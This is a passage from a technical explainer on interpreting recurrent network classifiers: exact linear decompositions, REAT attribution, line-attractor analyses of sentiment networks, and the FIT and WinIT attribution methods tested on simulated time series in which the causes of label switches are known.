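The text came from Wikipedia. The measure was bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode the next character given the network's prediction, so a lower value is better.

| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 | 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| GRU | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
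| Input-switched affine network | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

At the largest size, making the network exactly explainable did not worsen its predictions. Switching matrices from character to character is essential, since a linear network with the same matrix for every character achieved only 3.1 bits, barely better than the 3.3 bits of a model that treats earlier characters as independent evidence.

The results were weaker with more symbols. When Foerster and colleagues recoded the text as pairs of characters, which gives 729 possible inputs, the LSTM reached 3.4 bits per pair and the input-switched network 3.55. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger collection of text, the LSTM reached 1.1 bits per character with 44 million parameters, compared with 1.36 for an input-switched network with 41 million. The input-switched network needs a separate matrix for every symbol, so the number of parameters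 grows quickly as symbols are added. It also needs a finite list of inputs, whereas sensor readings such as a voltage or a steering angle can take any value. Foerster and colleagues left continuous inputs to future work.

### What gates take away

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state vector. Its update looks almost affine:

$$h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t)\odot g_t.$$

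But the network computes both the gate $u_t$ and the candidate $g_t$ from the previous state as well as the new input. The fifth word's contribution therefore depends on the first four words, so subtracting the first word's term does not show what the network would have done without that word.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, proposed a method called REAT that accepts this loss. It takes the gate values from one run as given and assumes that each step carries forward a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old state and adds something new. The contribution of word $t$ to the score of class $c$ at the last step $T$ is then

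$$a_t = V_c\left(e_t\odot\alpha_{t+1}\odot\alpha_{t+2}\odot\cdots\odot\alpha_T\right), \qquad e_t = h_t - \alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}.$$

The vector $e_t$ is what step $t$ added, and the factors after it give the share of $e_t$ that later gates let through. A GRU fits the assumption exactly, with $\alpha_t = u_t$. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues ignore the tanh between cell state and hidden state, which gives $\alpha_t = f_t\odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. This ratio can exceed 1 when the output gate opens, so it can't always be read as a share.

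They compared REAT with a naive version that sets $\alpha_t$ to 1, as though all earlier evidence survived. For the one-number network, the naive version gives the five inputs 1, −0.2, −0.16, −0.128 and −0.1024, so each zero gets a negative score for the forgetting that happened when it arrived. REAT, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, gives 0.4096 to the first input and nothing to the rest. Both lists add up to 0.4096. The sum is correct for any values of $\alpha_t$, even random ones, because neighbouring terms cancel, so completeness is not evidence that REAT has divided the credit properly.

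The better evidence comes from a deletion test. Du and colleagues took 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the highest contribution and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. For the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 with REAT, 0.253 with integrated gradients, the best rival, and 0.207 with the naive version. For the GRU, REAT led the best rival by only 0.311 to 0.301. Oddly, the lead was wider for the LSTM, where REAT's rule is approximate, than for the GRU, where it is exact. With 142 texts, the GRU lead may be chance. A second test checked whether positive words received higher scores for positive sentiment than negative words did. REAT came first or joint first in five of six comparisons, but this test measures agreement with human readers more than faithfulness to the network.

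One case is more convincing than the averages because Du and colleagues tested the attribution by changing the input. An LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT found that "terribly" contributed most to that label. As expected from the attribution, replacing the word switched the label to positive, with 81.29% confidence for "extremely" and 99.53% for "very".

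All these tests concern the final label, but the formula works for any prefix, so one can explain a switch by subtracting the contributions at two successive steps. An older word's contribution changes between those steps only because the newest gate scales it down, and in a GRU that gate depends on the new word and the old state together. One must choose whether to credit the erased word or the word that erased it. The same choice arose with p and q, and it also arises in relevance propagation, which is another way of passing credit back through gates.

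### One linear layer over every hidden state

NeuroView-RNN keeps the gates and changes the output layer. Barberan and colleagues set negative entries of each hidden state to zero, multiply the result by weights specific to that time step and class, and add the results across all steps. This often improved accuracy. On a data set of chlorine concentrations, the best version reached 84.0%, compared with 60.1% for the best ordinary network. On film reviews, it was one to two points less accurate than a GRU.

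The weights cannot explain a switch during the event, because the network gives no label until the sequence ends. They are also the same for every sequence, so they describe how the classifier treats step 10 in general. Multiplying them by the hidden states of one event gives contributions specific to that event, and adding these up step by step gives a running score. But the network was never trained on these partial sums, and their sign at step 10 cannot be treated as its label.

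Even the final label is hard to infer from the weights. On a data set with 24 time steps, setting the most heavily weighted step to zero cut accuracy from 96.4% to 72.7%, and zeroing five steps cut it to 43.9%. But with ten steps zeroed, accuracy was 89.5%. Barberan and colleagues attribute this recovery to removing steps with negative weights.

### Newer linear networks

Linear updates have returned, this time because computers can process all steps of a linear network in parallel during training. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) simplified the GRU into minGRU, whose gate and candidate depend only on the current input. minGRU accepts continuous inputs, and a single layer splits exactly, as the input-switched network does. But a single layer is weak. On a task that requires remembering some symbols and ignoring others, one layer was 37.0% accurate, two layers 96.8%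 and three layers 99.5%. The second layer's gates depend on the first layer's output, and therefore on the whole history, so the deeper networks no longer split exactly in terms of the original inputs.

State-space models such as Mamba face the same difficulty. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) rewrites a whole Mamba layer as $y = Hx$, a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights in $H$ depend on $x$, partly because the rewriting moves nonlinear functions into them. For example, it treats the activation function $x\cdot\sigma(x)$ as the input $x$ with weight $\sigma(x)$. The equation is correct, but removing an input changes the weights, so the input's share of the sum does not predict how the output would change. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) computes an influence score for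 each token (a word or piece of a word) directly from Mamba's matrices. The score measures a token's control over the later state, not its support for one class over another.

In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) separated the contributions of individual tokens within each Mamba layer. The separation was approximate because an activation function acts on a mixture of neighbouring tokens. When they retrained a model without that function, the error fell to zero, and translation quality fell only from 83.4 to 83.3 on a standard scale. This is encouraging, but the weights still depend on the input, and the error is zero only for each layer taken separately. Contributions combined across all layers matched reference word alignments less well than those from the best single layer.

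Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, analysed networks whose update is linear in the state, with coefficients that depend on the input. This family includes the input-switched network. Under a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory, these networks cannot decide whether a chain of links leads from one node of a graph to another, while a nonlinear recurrent network can. In the paper's experiments, all the models learned this task on graphs of up to 100 nodes, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect on graphs of up to 300. On repeated matrix multiplication, two recent linear designs, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet, did about as well as the nonlinear network. The accuracy lost by using a network that can be split exactly therefore depends heavily on the task, and an engineer can measure it by training a single-layer linear classifier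 alongside the LSTM.

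## Sentiment networks: the hidden state as a running tally

No exact formula splits an ordinary LSTM's score into one term per word, but the network may still behave almost linearly around the hidden states it visits in practice. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used this near-linear behavior to work out how recurrent networks tell positive reviews from negative ones. They found the hidden state works much like a running tally of positive and negative words. The label switches when the tally crosses the boundary between the two classes.

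They trained four designs: an LSTM, a GRU, a network with a single gate (the update gate RNN) and a plain recurrent network without gates. The texts were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also taken from film reviews. They compared the networks with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and ignores word order.

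| Test accuracy | Bag of words | Plain | Update gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

Counting words is nearly enough for this task. The bag-of-words model beat every network on IMDB and came within 2.5 points of the best network on the other two collections. One would therefore expect a network to learn a tally here, though it may be less likely to do so where the order of events matters more.

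### Where the state comes to rest

The analysis starts by looking for fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero. For a network with $N$ hidden units, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how far a state $h$ is from being fixed by

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2.$$

An optimiser lowered $q$ from many starting points, all drawn from states the network visits while processing reviews. The team accepted every state with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, about 500 points per network. Strictly speaking, many of these are slow points, where the state still changes slowly.

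The points lay along a curve. When the team started the network at a randomly chosen state it had visited and fed it zeros, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. Such a curve is called a line attractor. Nearby states move onto it but hardly move along it, so the position along the curve can store a number. This curve ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights $w$, which turn the hidden state into the margin $m_t = w^\top h_t + b$, so the stored number is roughly the margin of positive over negative.

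Near a fixed point $h^*$, a linear formula approximates the update. With $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$,

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

The matrix $J_{\text{rec}}$ holds the slopes of the update with respect to the previous state, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ holds its slopes with respect to the input. Certain directions in the state space, the eigenvectors of $J_{\text{rec}}$, keep their orientation when the matrix acts on them and only change in length. The factor by which the length changes is the eigenvalue $\lambda$, and a direction together with its eigenvalue is a mode. The effect of a word $x$ on the state $k$ steps later is then

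$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, \ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x.$$

From right to left, the first term, $J_{\text{inp}}x$, is the immediate change the word makes to the state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that change enters mode $a$, $\lambda_a^k$ gives the share that remains after $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it.

The slowest mode had an eigenvalue close to 1, and its $r_1$ pointed along the curve. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. This held at fixed points all along the curve, so on average a word changes the tally by a similar amount whatever its current value.

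The same approximation attributes a change of margin to directions in the hidden state:

$$m_t - m_{t-1} \approx \sum_a (w^\top r_a)\left[\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t + (\lambda_a - 1)\,\ell_a^\top \Delta h_{t-1}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the new word's contribution, and the second is the decay of the mode's previous value. This attribution is complete only to the extent that the linear approximation is accurate.

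### How long the tally lasts

The formula for how long a fixed forget gate preserves a memory also gives the time constant of a fading mode, $\tau = -1/\ln\lvert\lambda\rvert$:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Left after 10 steps | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 11% | almost nothing |
| 0.98 | 49.5 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 84% |

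In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. The average review was about 175 words, so the slowest mode could keep most of the evidence from the first sentence until the end of the review.

So the main tally's fading is unlikely to cause a switch within a review. In the one-number network that forgot its first input, the eigenvalue was 0.8 and the label switched four steps after that input. The switch would have taken 35 steps with an eigenvalue of 0.98 and 693 with 0.999. A slow tally can still cross the boundary by fading in a short text, but only if the margin was already tiny.

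Faster modes are more likely to cause a switch. Suppose the slow mode holds the margin at −0.3 and a word adds 0.5 through a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.8. The margin jumps to 0.2, then falls to 0.1, 0.02 and −0.044. The label switches to positive at the word and back to negative three steps later, although no later input has contradicted the word.

Real networks overshoot in this way. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that emotional words moved a GRU's score further at first than in the long run. The excess came from two modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens, and it took about 50 tokens to disappear. To test whether it mattered, they added 50 blank tokens to the end of each Yelp review, which raised the number of errors by 20 on a test set of roughly 40,000 reviews. The words had not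 changed, so the blanks must have switched at least 20 labels. More may have switched, because changes from wrong to right would offset some of the new errors, but the small net increase suggests that fading rarely decides a review's final label.

The GRU's learned initial state lay far from the line and strengthened the first few words of a review, much as "extremely" would. These words therefore shift the tally most, at a point when it holds little evidence, which makes early switches more likely. Moving the initial state to remove this effect caused 68 more test errors.

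### Words that change the effect of other words

A pure tally would give a review the same label in any word order. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words, the GRU's accuracy dropped by about four points, to near that of a bag-of-words model. The network must therefore use context, such as the "not" in "not bad".

They first studied context in an artificial language, where they knew the correct score at every step. Its words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. A trained GRU again had a line attractor. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line, where it stayed for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". Off the line, the matrix $J_{\text{inp}}$ is different, so the same word changes the tally by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

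To find modifiers in real reviews, they took the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed $J_{\text{inp}}$. The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero" and "two", which alter the meaning of "stars". For a word $x$ that follows a modifier, the change in its effect on the margin is

$$w^\top\left(J_{\text{inp}}\big|_{h^{\text{mod}}} - J_{\text{inp}}\big|_{h^*}\right)x,$$

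where $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state just after the modifier. They calculated this for 100 positive and 100 negative words. "The" made almost no difference, "extremely" strengthened both groups, and "not" pushed positive words in the negative direction and negative words in the positive direction. The state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Its two main sideways directions had mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so five words after "not" about 15% of the faster deflection and 31% of the slower one remained.

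This complicates the explanation of a switch. In "not bad", the label may switch to positive at "bad". The push from "bad" has the wrong sign when calculated at a fixed point on the line. Calculating it at the state after "not" corrects the sign, but still attributes the whole push to "bad" and gives "not" no credit for reversing it. The exactly explainable text network had the same problem with characters that only transformed the existing state. Deleting "not" and running the network again would reveal its role.

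Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also removed the hidden state's component in the three main modifier directions at every step. The network then gave similar scores to a plain positive review, a version with "extremely" and a version with "not". Over the whole test set, accuracy fell to about the level for shuffled reviews, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect. This is good causal evidence that the network needs these directions to reverse the effect of a word.

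They then built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model. They added 400 modifier words, whose influence decays over the words that follow, and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of the review. Accuracy on the Yelp reviews rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. An interpretable model therefore does nearly as well as the network, though similar accuracy does not mean that the two switch labels at the same words.

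### Triangles, tetrahedrons and other shapes

A line isn't enough to track more than two classes. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and $N$ scores have $N-1$ independent differences. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues found that the fixed points form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. They confirmed the dimension count in artificial tasks with up to ten classes and found the triangle and tetrahedron in networks that sort news articles by topic.

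Each corner of the triangular simplex belongs to one class, and the label is the class with the nearest corner. The word "football" pushes the state towards the sports corner from anywhere in the triangle. The label switches when the state crosses one of the lines that divide the triangle into three regions. These lines meet in the middle, where the next word can lead to any of the three labels. Further out along a dividing line, the choice is between only two classes.

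The shape depends on how the classes relate to each other. Networks that predict a rating from one to five stars used two dimensions instead of four, corresponding roughly to how positive a review is and how strongly worded. For these networks, "okay" is evidence for three stars, a middle label that two-class networks lack. If a text can have several labels at once, such as "admiration" and "approval", the network needs one dimension for each, and one label can switch without affecting the others. The shape also depends on training, since Aitken and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions.

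### When the state keeps moving after the last word

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) looks for the same structure in networks that identify what a user wants from a voice assistant. Its main data set, SNIPS, has 14,484 requests with seven intents, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. The simplex rule predicts six dimensions, but with 20 hidden units, a GRU and a plain network needed four and an LSTM needed five.

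The fixed points differed more than the dimensions did. The search found a few separate stable points rather than a continuous sheet, with five in a GRU with 10 hidden units and only three in one with 16. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a saddle point between each pair of stable points in the smaller GRU. A saddle point attracts the state from most directions and repels it along at least one. The states that flow into it form a surface, and states on either side of that surface drift towards different stable points.

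This creates another way for a label to switch without new evidence. On a line attractor, the state stays roughly where the last word left it. Here it keeps drifting, and the surface that determines where it drifts need not match the label boundary. A request could leave the state on the "play music" side of the label boundary but in a region from which it drifts towards "rate book". The label would then switch during the silence that follows. In the GRU with three stable points, at most three of the seven labels could remain after a long enough silence, assuming that the search found every stable point and the state does not end up in a cycle. The published classifiers avoid this by giving their label at the last word, but a device that keeps listening would need another safeguard.

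The hidden states for rare classes were less orderly. On ATIS, a set of air travel questions in which 74% share one intent, a GRU reached 93.7% accuracy but missed all six test questions about meals. The states for most rare intents crowded into one region. Those for questions about flight numbers formed a distinct group, but the output weights for that intent pointed in a different direction, and the network recognised only two of the eight questions. With so few examples this is only suggestive, but it is worth checking whether an unstable label comes from the output layer, which may be the cause even when the hidden state contains the evidence.

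### Average geometry and individual switches

These results don't show that the tally predicts the word at which a particular review changes its label. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested it on averages over many words and fixed points. They also compared the linear update with the real one, starting both from the true state before each word, and found an error of about 10% of the length of the state vector. That error is small enough for describing a path through the state space, but the margin is close to zero at a switch, so even a small error can change its sign.

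The linear version's errors add up over many steps. When the team ran it through whole reviews, it classified them much worse than the LSTM did. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor accuracy comes from approximating this LSTM, not from using a linear model. A fairer test of the tally would restart from the true state before every word and count how many real switches the linear update predicts and how many false ones.

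Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, reduced the accumulated error by training a second model together with the network. At each step the second model supplies the point for the linear approximation, and penalties during training keep that point nearly fixed and the two models' states close together. In one task, the network had to remember the latest sign of three separate inputs, so an output had to switch whenever its input changed sign. The trained GRU had eight fixed points, one for each combination of signs, and the linear model followed whole sequences with far less error than the standard method. Because the penalties shape the network during training, the method can't be used to explain a classifier that is already in use.

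Most interventions that cause or prevent switches have been done on networks trained for other purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studied networks that imitate a process jumping at random between a few conditions. In repeated runs of each network from the same starting state with the same random noise, silencing a small group of "kick neurons" prevented the jumps, and strengthening these neurons made the state overshoot its destination. Similar changes to control neurons left the jumps intact.

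*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) describes a way to cause a switch in networks that must remember "left" or "right" during a delay. The procedure shifts the hidden state by a set distance in a chosen direction early in the delay, and counts a flip if the final output lands close to the output for the opposite choice. The same procedure would sharply test the sentiment account. A shift along the line that just crosses the boundary should switch the label and keep it switched, while any effect of an equal shift off the line should mostly fade within tens of steps. For networks with separate stable points, the algorithm in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) computes the dividing surface, as it did for a small network trained to make a two-way choice. The distance from a state to that surface is the smallest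 push that would change the eventual choice.

### From words to noisy signals

In the Yelp networks, the average word was almost exactly a zero input, so the fixed points for zero input describe what happens while the network reads uninformative words. Sensor data lack this property. A zero from a steering sensor may mean that the car is going straight, and a zero from a heart monitor may mean that an electrode has come off. An engineer would have to choose a typical reading and look for the fixed points at that input, and other readings could give other fixed points. A classifier may also have no line of fixed points. In the recurrent image classifier of *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), a single stable point moved from step to step, and the hidden state followed it about one step behind.

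Noise poses a further problem, because a tally adds up noise as well as evidence. If every reading adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$ to a mode, the accumulated error after $n$ steps has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda^{2n}}{1-\lambda^2}}.$$

With an eigenvalue of 0.8, the expression levels off at about $1.7s$, and with 0.98 at about $5s$. As the eigenvalue approaches 1, the expression approaches $s\sqrt{n}$, which is $10s$ after 100 steps and keeps growing. A long memory therefore keeps a label from fading but also exposes it to switches caused by noise. For a sensor that takes 100 readings a second, a time constant of 49.5 steps is about half a second.

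Training with noise does not produce a perfect line either. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) trained plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs to keep track of a direction by adding up turning speeds, with noise in the hidden state. The networks had a slow, ring-shaped curve containing separate stable points and saddle points, so a stored direction drifts towards the nearest stable point. If a classifier's tally had the same structure, this drift alone could switch the label when the tally was close to the boundary.

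The closest evidence on time-series classifiers comes from Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 hidden units on two simulated tasks. In one, the network had to identify whether each of three sensors had deviated upwards or downwards. In the other, it had to identify the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. One to five blank inputs came before the answer, so the network had to retain the information until then.

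Their method looks for information relays, which are hidden units that carry information from the input to the answer. For a set of units $Y_R$, with $Y_0$ the remaining units, the relayed information is

$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}}; Y_R \mid Y_0).$$

The measure is the information shared by the input, the answer and the chosen units but absent from the remaining units. The search starts with all 12 units and repeatedly drops the one whose removal loses the least information, until one is left. Hintze and colleagues then set the selected units to zero after the network had received all the information. This damaged the answer that the units were supposed to carry, such as the block's size, more than the other two answers. Units seldom had a single meaning, since many carried information about more than one answer.

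In GRUs and LSTMs, the information stayed in the same units after about three steps. In plain networks trained with a fixed delay, it moved from unit to unit at every step. Attributing the label to single units before and after a switch would be misleading in such a network, since a unit can lose importance merely because the information has moved. Training with delays of varying length made the plain networks keep their information in place more often.

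Hintze and colleagues also note that a plain network trained to answer at step 11 may do so perfectly but fail if one more blank input delays the answer. They measured accuracy only on the final answer, so their knockouts show which units hold a memory but not which would switch a label partway through an event.

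## Simulated series in which the true cause of the switch is known

Researchers can grade an explanation of a label switch only if they know what caused the switch, and medical records and solar images don't include that information. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) therefore generated artificial series and labels by fixed rules, trained classifiers on them, and checked whether explanations pointed to the values that determined the labels under those rules. They call a quantity measured at every step, such as heart rate, a feature, and the value of one feature at one step an observation.

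### Three ways to plant a cause

The spike data have three features and 80 steps. Each feature follows its own random course, and the program adds spikes at random moments to about half of the features. The label is 0 until the first spike in one chosen feature, and 1 from then on. Later spikes in that feature and all spikes in the other two have no effect on the label, so only one of the 240 observations causes the switch. The task is deliberately easy, and the classifier ranked a random step labelled 1 above a random step labelled 0 with a probability of 0.99, so it had very probably learned the rule.

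In the state data, a hidden state determines which feature sets the label probabilities. The probability of label 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the current value of one feature in the first state and of a different feature in the second. On average, $x$ is 1.6 in the first state and −1.5 in the second. These values give label 1 a probability of about 0.83 and 0.18, so the more likely label usually changes when the state does. For each change of state, the answer key marks one observation, the value of the feature that sets the probabilities at the step when the state changes.

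The switch-feature data have three states, and a different feature determines the label probability in each. At each step the system stays in its current state with probability 0.95, so a state lasts about 20 steps on average. Each feature follows a smooth random curve drawn from a Gaussian process. The decisive features average 0.8, −1.0 and 0.8 in the three states, which correspond to probabilities of 0.69, 0.27 and 0.69 for the positive label. A move from the first state to the third therefore changes which feature matters but usually leaves the more likely label unchanged. A high score on this data set is evidence that a method detects changes in what the label depends on, but only partial evidence that it explains label switches.

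### How FIT scores an observation

Tonekaboni and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, Feature Importance in Time, or FIT. It starts from the shift in the classifier's probabilities between two steps and checks how much of that shift one feature can account for. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

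which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Let $P_t$ be the classifier's output at step $t$, and let $P_t^S$ be its output when it has the full history up to step $t-1$ but only the features in the set $S$ at step $t$. Then

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \parallel P_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(P_t \parallel P_t^S).$$

The first term measures how far the output moved between the two steps. The second measures how much of that shift remains unexplained when only $S$ is observed. If $S$ alone reproduces the new output, the second term is zero and the score of $S$ equals the whole shift.

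A classifier can't run with features missing, so a second network, the generator, fills them in. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained this recurrent network on the same series, without labels, to predict the next step's values and the correlations between them. Given the real value of $S$, the generator draws plausible values for the other features. The classifier runs on each completed step, and $P_t^S$ is the average of its outputs.

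Suppose a classifier reads a patient's pulse and temperature and chooses between A, stable, and B, deteriorating. The new readings lower the probability of A from 0.8 at the previous step to 0.3, so the label switches to B. To score the pulse, the generator keeps the real pulse and draws three temperatures, for which the classifier's probabilities of A are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, an average of 0.40. To score the temperature, the generator keeps the real temperature and draws pulses, and the average probability of A is 0.90.

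| Observed at the new step | Probability of A | Distance from the new output | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (previous output) | 0.80 | 0.583 | – |
| Pulse only | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.561 |
| Temperature only | 0.90 | 1.033 | −0.450 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0 | 0.583 |

The pulse explains almost the entire shift. The temperature gets a negative score because, with an ordinary pulse, it would have made A more likely than before. The two scores add up to 0.111, not 0.583, so FIT does not satisfy completeness.

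FIT measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the label changed. The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 that left the label at A in an earlier example gives a total of 0.69 to divide among the inputs, while the fall from 0.501 to 0.499 that switched the label gives only 0.000008. To explain switches, an engineer must first find them and then read the scores at those steps, even though the scores may be tiny.

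A more serious limitation is that FIT attributes a shift only to observations from the newest step. In the one-number network that forgot its first input, the label switched at step 5, when the reading was zero. Because that network has only one feature, the second term is zero and FIT attributes the whole shift to the zero reading. The true cause was the fading of the input from step 1.

### The results, and how low 0.17 is

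Tonekaboni and colleagues compared FIT with several existing methods. Their version of occlusion replaces one observation with a random number and measures how much the output changes. The random number may be far outside the feature's normal range, so they added augmented occlusion, which draws the replacement from values the feature takes elsewhere in the data. They also tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. DeepLIFT passes the difference from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input.

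Each method ranks all the observations by importance. For a given importance threshold, precision is the share of observations above it that are true causes, and recall is the share of true causes that are above it. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of observations that are true causes, which is close to zero here.

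| AUPRC | Spike | State | Switch-feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Occlusion | 0.894 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| LIME | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

Augmented occlusion performed best on the spike data, where the task only requires comparing the output with and without an observation. The gradient methods scored lower there because they highlighted every spike in the decisive feature, including those after the label had switched. On the state data, they often found the right feature but marked it as important for as long as the state lasted, so they missed the moment of change.

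FIT scored about four times as high as the next-best method on the state data and more than three times as high on the switch-feature data. But a score of 0.17 is still low. It means that, averaged over the levels of recall, about five in six of the observations FIT flagged were false alarms. The ratios are large mostly because the other methods did so badly. On the state data, their probability of ranking a true cause above another observation was between 0.48 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while FIT's was 0.80.

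FIT also depends heavily on its generator. When Tonekaboni and colleagues instead filled gaps with the previous value or the feature's mean, AUPRC fell from 0.15 to 0.03, the level of the rival methods. An engineer would therefore have to validate both the classifier and the generator before trusting the explanation.

When there is only one true cause, AUPRC falls sharply with small ranking errors. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, showed that it equals 1 if the true cause ranks first and $1/(2r)$ if it ranks in a lower place $r$. Dropping from first place to second cuts the score from 1 to 0.25. Fourth place out of 240 gives only 0.125, although the true cause still ranks above 98.7% of the other observations. Fourth place might be good enough for an engineer who inspects the top five observations by hand, but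 not for an automatic system that acts on the top one.

### Causes that take effect later

In the spike data, the label switches at the very step of the spike. Leung and colleagues made a small change to the rule, so that the label switches two steps after the spike, and several methods collapsed:

| AUPRC | Spike | Delayed spike |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 |
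| Occlusion | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

FIT fails here because its formula attributes a shift in the output only to observations from the same time step. The output does not change when the spike arrives, so FIT has no shift to attribute to it. When the output jumps two steps later, FIT attributes the jump to that step's observations, which did not cause it. On average, it ranked the true cause 168th out of 240, which is worse than guessing. Tonekaboni and colleagues had foreseen this problem and left delayed effects to later work. The gradient methods were almost unaffected because they trace an output back to the whole sequence.

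WinIT, the method of Leung and colleagues, stands for Windowed Feature Importance in Time. It scores an observation by its effect on a window of later outputs. Removing one observation is not enough, because the following values of the same feature often give away what it was. If a patient's temperature is 39 degrees for three hours, hiding the first hour conceals very little. WinIT therefore removes a whole stretch. Let $r(a,b)$ be the change in the output at step $b$ when a generator replaces every value of the feature from step $a$ to step $b$, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The credit of the observation at step $a$ for the output at step $b$ is

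$$I(a,b) = r(a,b) - r(a+1,b), \qquad I(b,b) = r(b,b).$$

The observation's final score is the average of $I(a,b)$ over the steps from $a$ to $a+N-1$, where $N$ is the length of the window.

Suppose the spike comes at step 10, and the probability of label 1 at step 12 is 0.95. Replacing steps 10 to 12 removes the spike and lowers that probability to 0.05, so $r(10,12)$ is 1.8. Replacing only steps 11 and 12 keeps the spike and leaves the probability unchanged, so the spike gets the full 1.8. Step 9 gets zero, the difference between $r(9,12)$ and $r(10,12)$, which are both 1.8. With a three-step window, the spike's score is the average of 0, 0 and 1.8, or 0.6. A two-step window would be too short to cover both the spike and the switch. Accordingly, WinIT's results on the delayed spikes improved until the window was three steps long and then levelled off. On real data, nobody knows the delay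 in advance, and the running time grows in proportion to the window length.

WinIT would also handle the one-number network better than FIT. If the generator fills the gaps with zeros, replacing the zeros from steps 2 to 5 changes nothing, so the first input gets all the credit for the output at step 5. But the credit has no sign, so it does not show that the switch came from a loss of support for A. WinIT also explains the outputs within its window, most of which do not involve a switch.

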